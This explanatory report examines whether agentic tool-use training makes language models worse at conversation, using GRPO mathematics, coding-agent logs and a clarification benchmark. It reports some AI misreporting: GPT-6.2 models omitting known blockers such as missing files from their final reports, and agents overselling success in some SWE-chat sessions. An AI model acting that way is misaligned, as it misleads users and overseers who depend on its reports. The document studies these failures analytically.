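# Does training language models for autonomous tool use make them worse in conversation?

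## Training a model to act and training it to converse

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Most of what people recognise as its behaviour comes from post-training, in which developers show the model good responses, score its attempts, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to match. For some years, developers mainly aimed to make a model that people could talk to. They now also train models as agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools. An agent can search the web, run commands and edit files, often without any human messages between steps. Some users say that the same models have become worse at conversation, and a few developers have admitted to a trade-off of this kind.

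Agentic training is post-training that uses rewards or demonstrations to teach a model to complete multi-step tasks through tool calls, usually with no person taking part in the task. Whether it makes a model worse at conversation is a causal question that is difficult to answer.

### One request, two systems

Suppose a small shop's software writes each month's sales to a file, and something about that export has broken. The shop's bookkeeper types "fix the failing export".

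A chat model without tools has only that sentence to go on. It can ask which export and what the error message was, or it can list the usual causes and offer some code. The bookkeeper tries the code and pastes back the result. The model learns about the software only through the bookkeeper, so it can't make progress if it asks poor questions or misreads the answers.

An agent starts from the same sentence with more around it. Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from a course on post-training, describes today's systems as weights plus tools plus a harness, the software loop that carries out the model's requests and feeds back the results. Ahead of the bookkeeper's message stands a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. Instead of prose, the model may then write a tool call:

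`{"id": "call_1", "name": "run_command", "input": {"command": "pytest tests/test_export.py"}}`

At this point the model has only emitted a structured request, which other software then executes, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The name specifies the tool, and the input supplies its arguments. The identifier links the eventual result to this call, as the field `call_id` does in OpenAI's *Function calling*. If the command crashes, the harness can mark the result as an error with a flag described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

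Suppose the command works, and the tool result shows that thirteen tests passed and one failed because it expected the date 2026-03-01 but found 01/03/2026. The harness appends this result to the transcript, and the model continues from there. It calls one tool to read the export code and another to change the date format, then runs the tests again, and all fourteen pass. The model then writes its first message without a tool call, which ends the loop and goes to the bookkeeper as the final reply: "Fixed the date format in the sales export. All 14 tests pass."

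That is an ordinary session. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a very similar one, in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. Only the last of its four turns is plain text for the user. The agent could have asked the user a question, since the same toolkit includes a tool for that. But that tool is one of several, alongside the shell and the file editor, and the agent can continue the work without using it.

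In this case the agent should have asked the bookkeeper. A failing test can be fixed by changing either the code or the test. If the accountant's software reads day-first dates, the export was right, the test was outdated, and the agent has broken a working file. Nothing in the code shows which fix is right, but the bookkeeper could have answered in five seconds. A chat model might have learned the answer by chance, because it had to talk to the bookkeeper anyway.

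### Learning from examples and learning from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. For each example, training raises the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the example contains. The loss for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and the sum runs over the response only. Developers usually mask the system prompt and the user's messages, as Lambert, in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, notes, so the model learns to produce the assistant's side. In an agent's example the response is a whole session of tool calls. Developers mask the tool results too, because the model has no business learning to predict what the outside system will return. What remains is whatever the demonstrated agent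 did. If the demonstrations never stop to consult anyone, the model learns to work like that.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, and something assigns it a score. The update then makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely and those of bad rollouts less likely. "Good" needs a yardstick, and the yardstick in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, is the model's other attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

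$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the model attempts the export task eight times and passes the tests twice, with a pass scored 1 and a failure 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses this bias and a variant that leaves out the division.

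If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of the method, most visible on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, write the standard update as

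$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})\right],$$

with one advantage $A(\tau)$ for the whole rollout $\tau$, one set of weights $\theta$, and a sum over its tokens $c_t$, whether they belong to a tool call or not. Tool results drop out here as well: Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule as training on the tokens the model produced and no others. The sentence to the bookkeeper at the end of the session therefore gets exactly the same push as the edit that made the tests pass. If the edit worked and the sentence was misleading, both become more likely.

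### Where the score comes from

Training for conversation and training for tool use mostly differ in where the reward comes from, but the algorithm works the same way whatever the source.

Conversation rarely has a correct answer to check against. Developers fall back on preferences in such cases, as Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, puts it. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a single score $r$. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores, which leads to the loss

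$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. RL then trains the language model to write replies that score well, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Tool-use tasks often have an answer to check. In the coding-agent stage that *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes, the model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, where it can only run shell commands. When it finishes, the task's tests run against the final state of the machine and return 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. The developers drop groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, for the reason above. The model has no user to ask questions while it works, and no one reads its closing message.

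Human comparisons and tests miss different problems. A person comparing two replies about the export could notice that in one of them the model had checked which date format the accountant needs, which a test might miss. The same person could also believe a confident account of a repair that doesn't work, which a test would catch.

An agent's reward could in principle cover its conversation as well as its actions, though test-based rewards don't. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge model checks a reply against a written rubric, one yes-or-no criterion at a time, with positive weights for things the reply should do and negative weights for things it shouldn't. The reward is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. A rubric could include "asks about the date format". Developers can also use several sources of reward in one run. One configuration in *Where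 and What to Reward?* (2026) scores mathematics prompts with a rule-based checker and chat prompts with a reward model.

### What counts as good conversation

Conversational responsiveness is how well a model attends to the person it is working with. Here, "worse to talk to" means less responsive in this sense, because the phrase can also cover many other things, some of which have little to do with whether the model is useful to the person. Responsiveness has five parts, all of which an observer can look for in a transcript.

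1. The model grasps what the person is after, including what they left unsaid. The bookkeeper wants a file that the accountant can open. Passing tests are a means to that.
2. It asks when the answer would change what it does, and otherwise gets on with the work. "Which program reads this file?" is worth an interruption and "Shall I run the tests now?" is not.
3. It takes up corrections and sticks to them. If the bookkeeper says to leave the dates alone, the dates stay alone, including forty tool calls later.
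4. It answers the question. When the bookkeeper wants to know why the export broke, another patch is not an answer.
5. It reports results and obstacles truthfully: what it changed, what it didn't check, what stopped it.

Asking questions is the hardest of these to judge, because the observer has to know what the person knew. Counting the questions isn't enough, since a model fails this part if it checks in before every step or if it never checks in.

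Responsiveness is different from warmth, prose style and agreeableness. A curt agent that stops to ask about the date format is more responsive than a charming one that guesses. Agreeableness can even work against responsiveness. If the bookkeeper insists that the tests all passed yesterday and the log shows that they didn't, the agreeable reply is to go along with it. Preference scores don't separate these qualities. Lambert points out that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and more into one number. A model's score can therefore fall because its answers got shorter, even if it understands what people want as well as before. The score can also stay the same when the model stops asking important questions.

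### Worse than what?

Negative transfer occurs when training on one skill leaves another worse than it would have been without that training. A model can therefore improve at conversation and still have been harmed by its agentic training. The idea is older than language models, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) traces it to early experiments in which learning from a dissimilar task hurt performance on the target task.

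The exact condition comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Let $T$ be data for the target skill, $S$ data from some other source, $A$ the training procedure, and $R$ the expected error on the target skill. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R\big(A(S, T)\big) > R\big(A(\varnothing, T)\big),$$

and the difference between the two sides measures how bad it is. Here $T$ is the conversation data and $S$ the agentic training. The right-hand side is a counterfactual model, one that went through the same procedure with the agentic part left out.

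Both models in the comparison have to be trained with the same procedure, apart from the agentic training. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing a model with the best one that any other method could have produced from the target data, because the gap may then come from the method. The same objection applies to comparing a new model with last year's or a competitor's. Between releases, a developer may change the base model, the conversation data, the reward models and the system prompt, any of which could account for a difference. Suppose last year's model scored 70 on a test of responsiveness, and this year's scores 74 but would have scored 78 without agentic training. Users see an improvement, but the agentic training has still caused negative transfer. If this year's model would have scored 72 without agentic training, then the training helped.

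A model "without agentic training" could be one whose developer skipped that stage and stopped early, or one whose developer spent the same computing budget on more conversation data. An agentic model that converses better than the first may well converse worse than the second. Comparing it with the first isolates the effect of agentic training on conversational skill, while comparing it with the second also accounts for what else the developer could have done with the computing budget. Both comparisons are reasonable, but people who have different ones in mind will misunderstand each other.

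Outsiders can seldom make either comparison, because each requires a second model that differs only in the training being studied. Developers usually don't release that model, if they trained it at all.

### Four ways to end up with a weaker conversationalist

If a model turns out to be less responsive than it should be, there are at least four possible explanations, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

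An earlier version of the model may have asked sensible questions, then lost that skill when later training for tool use changed the weights it depended on. Interference is the term for two skills getting in each other's way because the model learns them in the same weights. One proposed mechanism is gradient conflict, where the two objectives call for opposing changes to those weights. Showing that the skill was overwritten requires running versions of the model saved during training through the same conversations, with the same system prompt and tools. The skill should be present in early versions and missing from later ones.

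A model may also converse poorly because it was never properly trained to, as the effort went elsewhere. Lambert cites a remark from the developers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model that, as training environments multiply, each domain contributes few examples to any one batch and its signal gets diluted. In this case, saved versions of the model would show no decline, because it never had the skill. Adding conversation data while leaving the agentic training unchanged would be a useful test. If responsiveness improves and tool use holds steady, the problem was how the training budget was divided, and there is little reason to think that one model can't do both well.

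A third possibility is that the reward discouraged asking questions. Stopping to ask may have used up steps or ended the attempt with the task unfinished, in which case training reduced asking because it lowered the score. An experiment could test this by varying the reward while keeping the tasks and the starting model fixed. It would also help to check whether the attempts that stopped to ask scored below the average of their group of rollouts.

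Finally, the model may still have the skill, but the interface may fail to elicit it. The interface is everything outside the fixed weights that shapes behaviour, including the system prompt, message format, tools and surrounding software. Lambert observes that the same models behave very differently in different harnesses, and Anthropic advises developers to use its published tool formats where they exist, because Claude trained on those exact formats and calls them more reliably. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the interface while keeping the weights fixed. If the model asks the questions again under a different system prompt, it had the ability all along. A negative result is weaker evidence, because another prompt might have worked.

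More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, and the obvious observations tend to fit several of them. For example, if a model asks users fewer questions as agentic RL proceeds, training could have overwritten the behavior or the reward could have discouraged it. A second run on the same tasks, with a reward that doesn't discourage asking, would help distinguish the two. Even if a system prompt restores the questions, training may still be responsible for the decline, because the model may not have needed such a prompt before.

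## What has been observed in released models and coding agents

Outsiders can't make a proper comparison because they don't have a version of the same model trained without the agentic training. They do have an admission by one developer, that developer's own test results, logs of programmers working with agents, a benchmark of whether models ask questions, and many complaints. This evidence can't show that agentic training made models worse in conversation, but it can count against explanations that don't fit all of it.

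### OpenAI's admission about GPT-5.2

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about feedback that GPT-5.2, released the month before, was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman answered, as Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. He still thought it had good reasons to do so, but it had "limited bandwidth", and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

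This is decent evidence that the writing got worse. Chief executives don't often agree in public that a flagship product took a step back.

That sentence is much weaker evidence about why the writing got worse. "Bandwidth" presumably means the company's people, computing time and attention. A team building coding environments isn't collecting good prose or checking that the reward model still prefers readable answers, so the writing could get worse through neglect. If the cause were interference, the coding training itself would have damaged the writing, even if OpenAI had kept a second team working full-time on prose.

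Improving the prose should reduce coding ability somewhat if the two skills interfere, but not if OpenAI merely neglected writing. Altman seems to expect that writing can improve without that loss. He hoped that later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, and he said that even models built for coding should write well. He would probably have been more careful if he believed that the two skills competed for the same weights. But he was answering on the spot, and an executive might cite "limited bandwidth" in either case.

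The admission is also about writing quality, which is only partly related to this question. Clumsy prose makes reports harder to follow, so it affects responsiveness, but a model can write badly and still ask the right question at the right moment. "Reasoning, coding, engineering" covers more than agentic training, since a model can get better at mathematics without making tool calls. GPT-4.5 was also a demanding standard of comparison, because OpenAI had launched it in February 2025 as a model for natural interaction and writing, whereas GPT-5.2 was sold on spreadsheets, presentations, code and multi-step projects.

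OpenAI's later claims cover behavior as well as prose. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions. This closely matches what this report means by "asks when needed".

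In the same announcement, OpenAI also admits that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent in the middle of a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. This failure to take corrections occurs in long agentic work and is more relevant here than Altman's admission, though it got less attention. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra changes course when asked and answers side questions without dropping the task.

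Only one of these communication claims comes with figures. GPT-6 Astra is about a third as likely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate what it can do, and its rate on an internal hallucination benchmark is 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. Astra is also a much stronger agent. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, up from 37.3% for Sol, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7%.

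OpenAI reports that this release is better to work with, which would be unexpected if every gain in agentic skill made a model worse in conversation. I would be cautious about relying on this, since the source is a launch announcement and gives no numbers for how well the model asks questions or takes corrections. It also compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol but not with GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show whether the promise about writing was kept.

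### Obstacles missing from the final report

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

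OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the release, covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the card's overview point by point. By his account, the models were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work, meaning that a model ran into a problem, such as a missing file, and then left it out of its report.

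Suppose the bookkeeper's agent looks for the accountant's import specification, finds that the file is missing, picks a date format anyway and reports that it has fixed the export. The agent has taken no improper action, but it hasn't told the bookkeeper that the specification was missing, which would have prompted them to call the accountant. This session would pass a test of improper actions but fail a test of reporting, so the two scores can diverge, as they did here.

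*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a headline from the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline omits what the model is being compared with. Even with that comparison, the ratio would be hard to use without the underlying rates. An increase from 1% to 2% and one from 20% to 40% are both doublings, but only the second would change how a sensible person works with the agent.

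Agentic training is an obvious possible cause, because a reward that checks only the final state of a machine gives the model no reason to mention what went wrong along the way. Another possible cause, unrelated to tools, is training for brevity. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertises better results with fewer output tokens for the new models, and that its prompting guide describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default. A model that has learned to write less has to leave something out, and an awkward detail about a missing file is easy to omit. OpenAI's use of the word "deception" suggests a more troubling reading, in which the omission makes the work look better than it is. Comparing two releases can't separate these explanations, because the releases differ in all of these respects at once.

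OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduced the omissions, though they may not have eliminated them. The weights stayed the same, so the model was already able to report obstacles more honestly but didn't do so unprompted. Training may still have caused that default, since GPT-6 Astra left out fewer obstacles in the same tests. Because the instructions are in Codex, developers who build on the model directly have to supply their own.

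This is the best evidence from any released model of a decline in one specific part of responsiveness. A developer ran an older and a newer model through the same tests and published an unfavorable result. The result is weak evidence that *agentic training* caused the decline, about as weak as Altman's remark.

### Programmers and agents at work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents, which are better evidence of how often things go wrong in ordinary use than tests that a developer designs. The sessions come from more than 700 public code repositories and contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The programmers had all installed Entire, which logs the agent's actions alongside the code the programmer finally kept, and had agreed to publish the logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's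 coding agent, and the figures on asking and interrupting come only from those sessions.

Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's prompt to the end of the agent's response. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or said that something was broken. Users therefore stepped in on about half of all turns, or roughly sixteen times for every question the agent asked.

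Most of the five hundred interventions can't simply be questions that the agent failed to ask, although Baumann and colleagues are probably partly right to suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. Pushback is highest, at 74%, in two kinds of work. One of them is user interface design, where people often don't know what they want until they see a version they dislike. The most common kind of user is what the researchers call an expert nitpicker, who has a fixed goal and keeps making precise corrections. And when a user reports that a feature is still broken, better testing by the agent would have helped more than a question.

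Some of the interruptions may be a good sign. In Claude Code's planning mode, the model calls a particular tool when it has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. That tool makes up 0.1% of all calls, but it is the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. People read the plan, see that it is wrong and step in before the agent changes any code. However, the interface provides this opportunity, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself when to consult the user.

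The 3% figure is also uncertain. The researchers' example of a clarification stop is a call to a dedicated question tool, so they probably don't count questions that the agent asks in its closing message. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, by McCain and colleagues, found a much higher share of stops, and Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. Because both studies cover the same product, differences in definitions and samples must explain much of the gap. I think it's safe to say that the agent rarely stops for clarification, but not to rely on the exact figure.

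No one knows how often agents should ask clarifying questions. Half of the turns last about 20 seconds or less. The most common specific request is for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), and an agent can usually explain a function without asking anything first.

Most sessions end well despite all the corrections. The researchers had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100. It gave 87.5% of them at least 50, with a mean of 73.2, and human annotators who rated 100 sessions gave a mean of 78.3. These scores are somewhat too high because the data leave out sessions in which the programmer gave up, discarded everything and committed nothing. If such sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the mean would drop to 65.9. At 30%, it would drop to 51.2.

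The researchers read the fifty sessions with the lowest ratings. Often the user had ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful, or the agent had produced work unrelated to the request. In one session with a score of 10, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation even though the user repeatedly pointed out the mistake. Such failures to understand what the user wants and to take corrections do occur in real use, though the ratings suggest that sessions this bad are unusual.

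Coding agents also rarely oversell their success, at least in ways that observers can detect. Baumann and colleagues report that the research group Transluce reviewed SWE-chat sessions and found that the agent oversold its success in 1.8% of them. For a programmer who runs one session a day, this would happen about once every eight weeks. If the rate doubled, I doubt that many people would notice. That is a reason to want tests like OpenAI's and not to expect user complaints to track this part of responsiveness closely.

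We can't tell from SWE-chat's data whether agentic training made models worse in conversation, because no comparable log exists of models without that training doing the same work for the same people. The closest evidence is that the rate of interruptions stayed stable over the eight months of collection. One might expect it to rise if each new generation of models were clearly harder to steer. But eight months is short, and the work changed in the meantime. Sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the committed code went from under 20% of the total to over 50%. The sample is also unusual. It consists of early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

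### Asking when told to ask

An agent that seldom asks clarifying questions may not notice that a request is ambiguous, or it may notice and proceed anyway. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured the ability to notice ambiguity, under conditions that largely supplied the inclination to ask.

The language model GPT-4o made each of 750 programming problems with known solutions less clear in three ways: removing the goal, removing a necessary constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. For example, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". Three senior engineers reviewed the results, and about 12% of the raw versions were rewritten or discarded. The agent being tested then talks to a scripted user. If it asks about a detail in the script, such as the sort order, the user provides it. If it asks about anything else,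 the user replies that there are no specific requirements and that it should follow standard practice. The conversation ends when the agent writes code or after five turns.

Every agent worked under the same system prompt, which told it to ask when an instruction was ambiguous and not to guess.

The main score is recall, the share of the missing details that the agent had recovered by the end of the conversation:

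$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{missing details the agent recovered}}{\text{all missing details}}.$$

The last column of the table gives the average turn in which a recovered detail came to light.

| Agent | Missing goal | Missing constraint | Vague term | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.867 | 1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 1.72 |
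| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.785 | 1.77 |
| O3 | 0.822 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 1.77 |
| CodeX-GPT5 | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.768 | 1.68 |
| O4 | 0.715 | 0.718 | 0.703 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.657 | 0.623 | 0.649 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.644 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 1.65 |
| Aider-GPT5 | 0.393 | 0.389 | 0.405 | 1.58 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 1.60 |

Recall depends much more on the agent than on the type of ambiguity. No agent's recall varies by more than seven points across types, while the top and bottom agents in the table differ by more than fifty. Five of the eleven agents had their highest recall on vague terms, so the recall figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that vague terms are the hardest case. The conclusion does hold when the model asks no questions. GPT-4o, writing code directly from the ambiguous instructions, solved 6.7% of the problems with a vague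 term, 9.8% of those with a missing goal and 10.4% of those with a missing constraint. When the ambiguity was resolved, it solved 89%.

The turns column averages only over details that the agent recovered. CodeLlama recovered few, so its low average of 1.60 is easy to misread as efficiency. In the paper's example, CodeLlama responded to the request to "organize" the list by writing code that sorted it in ascending order, without mentioning the choice. GPT5-Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder eventually clarified this too, after asking about the structure of the items and how to handle the id.

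Judging by their names, Aider-GPT5 and CodeX-GPT5 are the same model in two different coding tools, yet recall was about 0.40 in one and 0.75 in the other. That difference is larger than the one between Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Coder. If so, the software around a model can affect the questions it asks as much as the choice of model does, and some of what users attribute to training may come from the tool.

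Most of the strong coding agents in ClarEval are good at asking clarifying questions, and one of the oldest models is the worst at it. A simple trade-off between agentic training and conversational skill would produce the opposite pattern. These results don't refute such a trade-off, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and ClarEval includes no pair of models that differ only in their agentic training.

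In its breakdown by type of ambiguity, the benchmark paper prints the same single-turn figures under two different metrics, so I have used the results from longer conversations here. I would not draw conclusions from small differences between agents. The problems are short puzzles, with no files to search and no long task to interrupt, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Still, it is suggestive when read alongside SWE-chat. When told to ask questions, good agents recover most of the missing information, often in the first or second turn. In real work, where the typical user doesn't begin by inviting questions, Claude Code seldom stops to ask. It seems more likely that agents have this skill but don't use it than that training removed it, and the Codex repair also supports this interpretation. If so, the likelier explanations are a reward that discouraged asking and an interface that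 doesn't prompt it. This interpretation is tentative because the two datasets involve different models, tasks and definitions of a question. But it seems worth trying to train agents to ask questions, with someone there to answer.

### Complaints and rankings

Users complain about nearly every release, but reactions on GPT-6.2's launch day were particularly harsh. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, collects some of them. Eight minutes after launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. The developer Theo Browne wrote a long post about hating it, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found it very unstable and odd. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers' recurring complaints included unproductive loops, tasks that the models abandoned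 too early, and summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. Testers also praised GPT-6.2 Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed.

There are many ways for such complaints to be sincere and still say little about training:

- The testers may have had a different model. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that the company made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers missed them. A verdict that appears eight minutes after launch has to rest mostly on the earlier version.
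- Old prompts can misfire. OpenAI's guide suggests revisiting instructions to be concise, now that the model is concise anyway. Anyone who left such a line in their system prompt may have got summaries that were terse twice over.
- Safety filters can look like bad manners. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. From the user's chair, that can be hard to distinguish from a model that gives up.
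- One name can cover several models. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differed slightly from the one in Codex and the API.

Expectations also rise. Part of Mollick's criticism was that this was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without obvious progress, and a model can draw that criticism without being worse than its predecessors. People who are content with a new model mostly use it without commenting on it.

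I would give the testers' complaints a little weight on one point, the confusing summaries, because OpenAI's tests, using a different method, found that reports left out obstacles. A confusing summary and an incomplete one are different faults, but both concern how the agent reports back to the user.

On the same day, GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It scored 62, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. 极客公园 presents this as a split between scores on paper and real experience. The two are easy to reconcile, because the index measures what a model can do, and a very capable model can still be tiresome to work with.

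A chat preference ranking, in which people vote between two replies without knowing which model wrote each, would address the question more directly. If the strongest agent models also led that ranking, a general trade-off between agentic and conversational ability would be hard to believe. Negative transfer would still be possible, since a rich lab can spend more on everything and top both rankings anyway. Votes on single replies would also miss much of what matters here, because voters judge how well an answer reads without seeing whether the model still remembers, forty tool calls later, an instruction not to change the dates.

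## What a reward for finished tasks teaches about the user

Good coding agents ask useful questions when a system prompt tells them to, but they seldom ask in ordinary work. A reward for finished tasks can produce this pattern even if it doesn't depend on the user, because asking a question uses up part of the attempt that the reward scores.

### Asking when no one can answer

Suppose a developer turns the broken sales export into a training task. The model gets the bookkeeper's request, the code and a shell, but it can't contact the bookkeeper. Hidden tests accept only one of two date formats, and nothing in the files shows which. In six of eight attempts, the model picks a format and carries on, and three of those pass. In the other two, it stops to ask which program reads the file. Asking ends the session with the export still broken, so both attempts score 0.

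The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group, a correct guess gets an advantage of +1.29. A wrong guess that breaks the accountant's file gets −0.77, and so does asking the right question. The six guesses average +0.26, so training makes guessing more likely.

A model could also ask through a dedicated tool, receive an error or a canned reply, and then guess. The question then uses up one turn instead of the whole attempt, but it still earns no reward. Asking falls further behind guessing as the guesses improve. In the example, it trails by 1.03 standard deviations, and it would trail by 1.63 if four guesses in five passed.

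The choice of training tasks adds to this. Developers often drop tasks that fail on every attempt, including any that no one could solve without the bookkeeper's answer. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), on the AI lab Reflection AI's first open-weight model, describes using a judge to flag tool-use tasks with unclear or contradictory requests. Such filtering is sensible because vague tasks are unreliable tests, but it leaves mostly tasks on which the model can succeed without asking the user anything.

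Real requests are often vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, describes a benchmark drawn from its engineers' sessions. The median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the company examined.

### How quickly a habit fades

How far training shifts a behaviour depends on how common the behaviour already is, as well as on what it earns. Reflection AI borrows an equation from population genetics to describe this. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts (a plain number here, unlike the model $\pi_\theta$), its log-odds are $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, and they change as

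$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi).$$

Time $t$ is measured in training batches. The selective advantage $g$ is how much better rollouts with the behaviour score than rollouts without it, in standard deviations of the reward within a group. In the export example, $g$ for asking is −1.03. The product $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for how fast the training recipe learns. Reflection AI fitted it on one completed run and then reused it.

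The equation follows from GRPO. In each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. Advantages within a group average to zero, so if the average advantage is $g$ higher for rollouts with the behaviour, it must be $(1-\pi)g$ for them and $-\pi g$ for the rest. Multiplying each by its frequency and by $\kappa\eta$ gives a gain in log-weight of $\kappa\eta g\pi(1-\pi)$ for the behaviour and an equal loss for the alternative. The log-odds are the difference between the two log-weights, so they rise by twice that amount.

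Training makes a behaviour more common when $g$ is above zero and less common when $g$ is below zero. When $g$ is near zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when the behaviour occurs in half of all rollouts and approaches zero when it is very rare or nearly universal, so in those cases training barely changes how often it occurs.

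To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model asks first in 30% of rollouts and $2\kappa\eta$ is 0.1 per batch. The table shows how often it would ask later in training.

| Batches | $g = -0.5$ | $g = 0$ | $g = +0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 21% | 30% | 43% |
| 100 | 16% | 30% | 59% |
| 200 | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 400 | 5% | 30% | 92% |

The decline slows as questions become rare, so they never quite vanish. Because they are rare, bringing them back is also slow. With $g = +0.5$, going from 1% to 30% would take about 2,100 batches.

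Reflection AI ran into this problem when it wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer. The model rarely did so at first, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Before RL, the developers had to add demonstrations, two-thirds of which were abstentions.

### Explanations and reports

The closing report to the bookkeeper is different, because the test result is the same whether the report is honest or misleading. Training makes each report more or less likely along with the rest of its rollout, but over many attempts these effects cancel out. $g$ is therefore near zero for honest reporting when the reward depends only on the tests.

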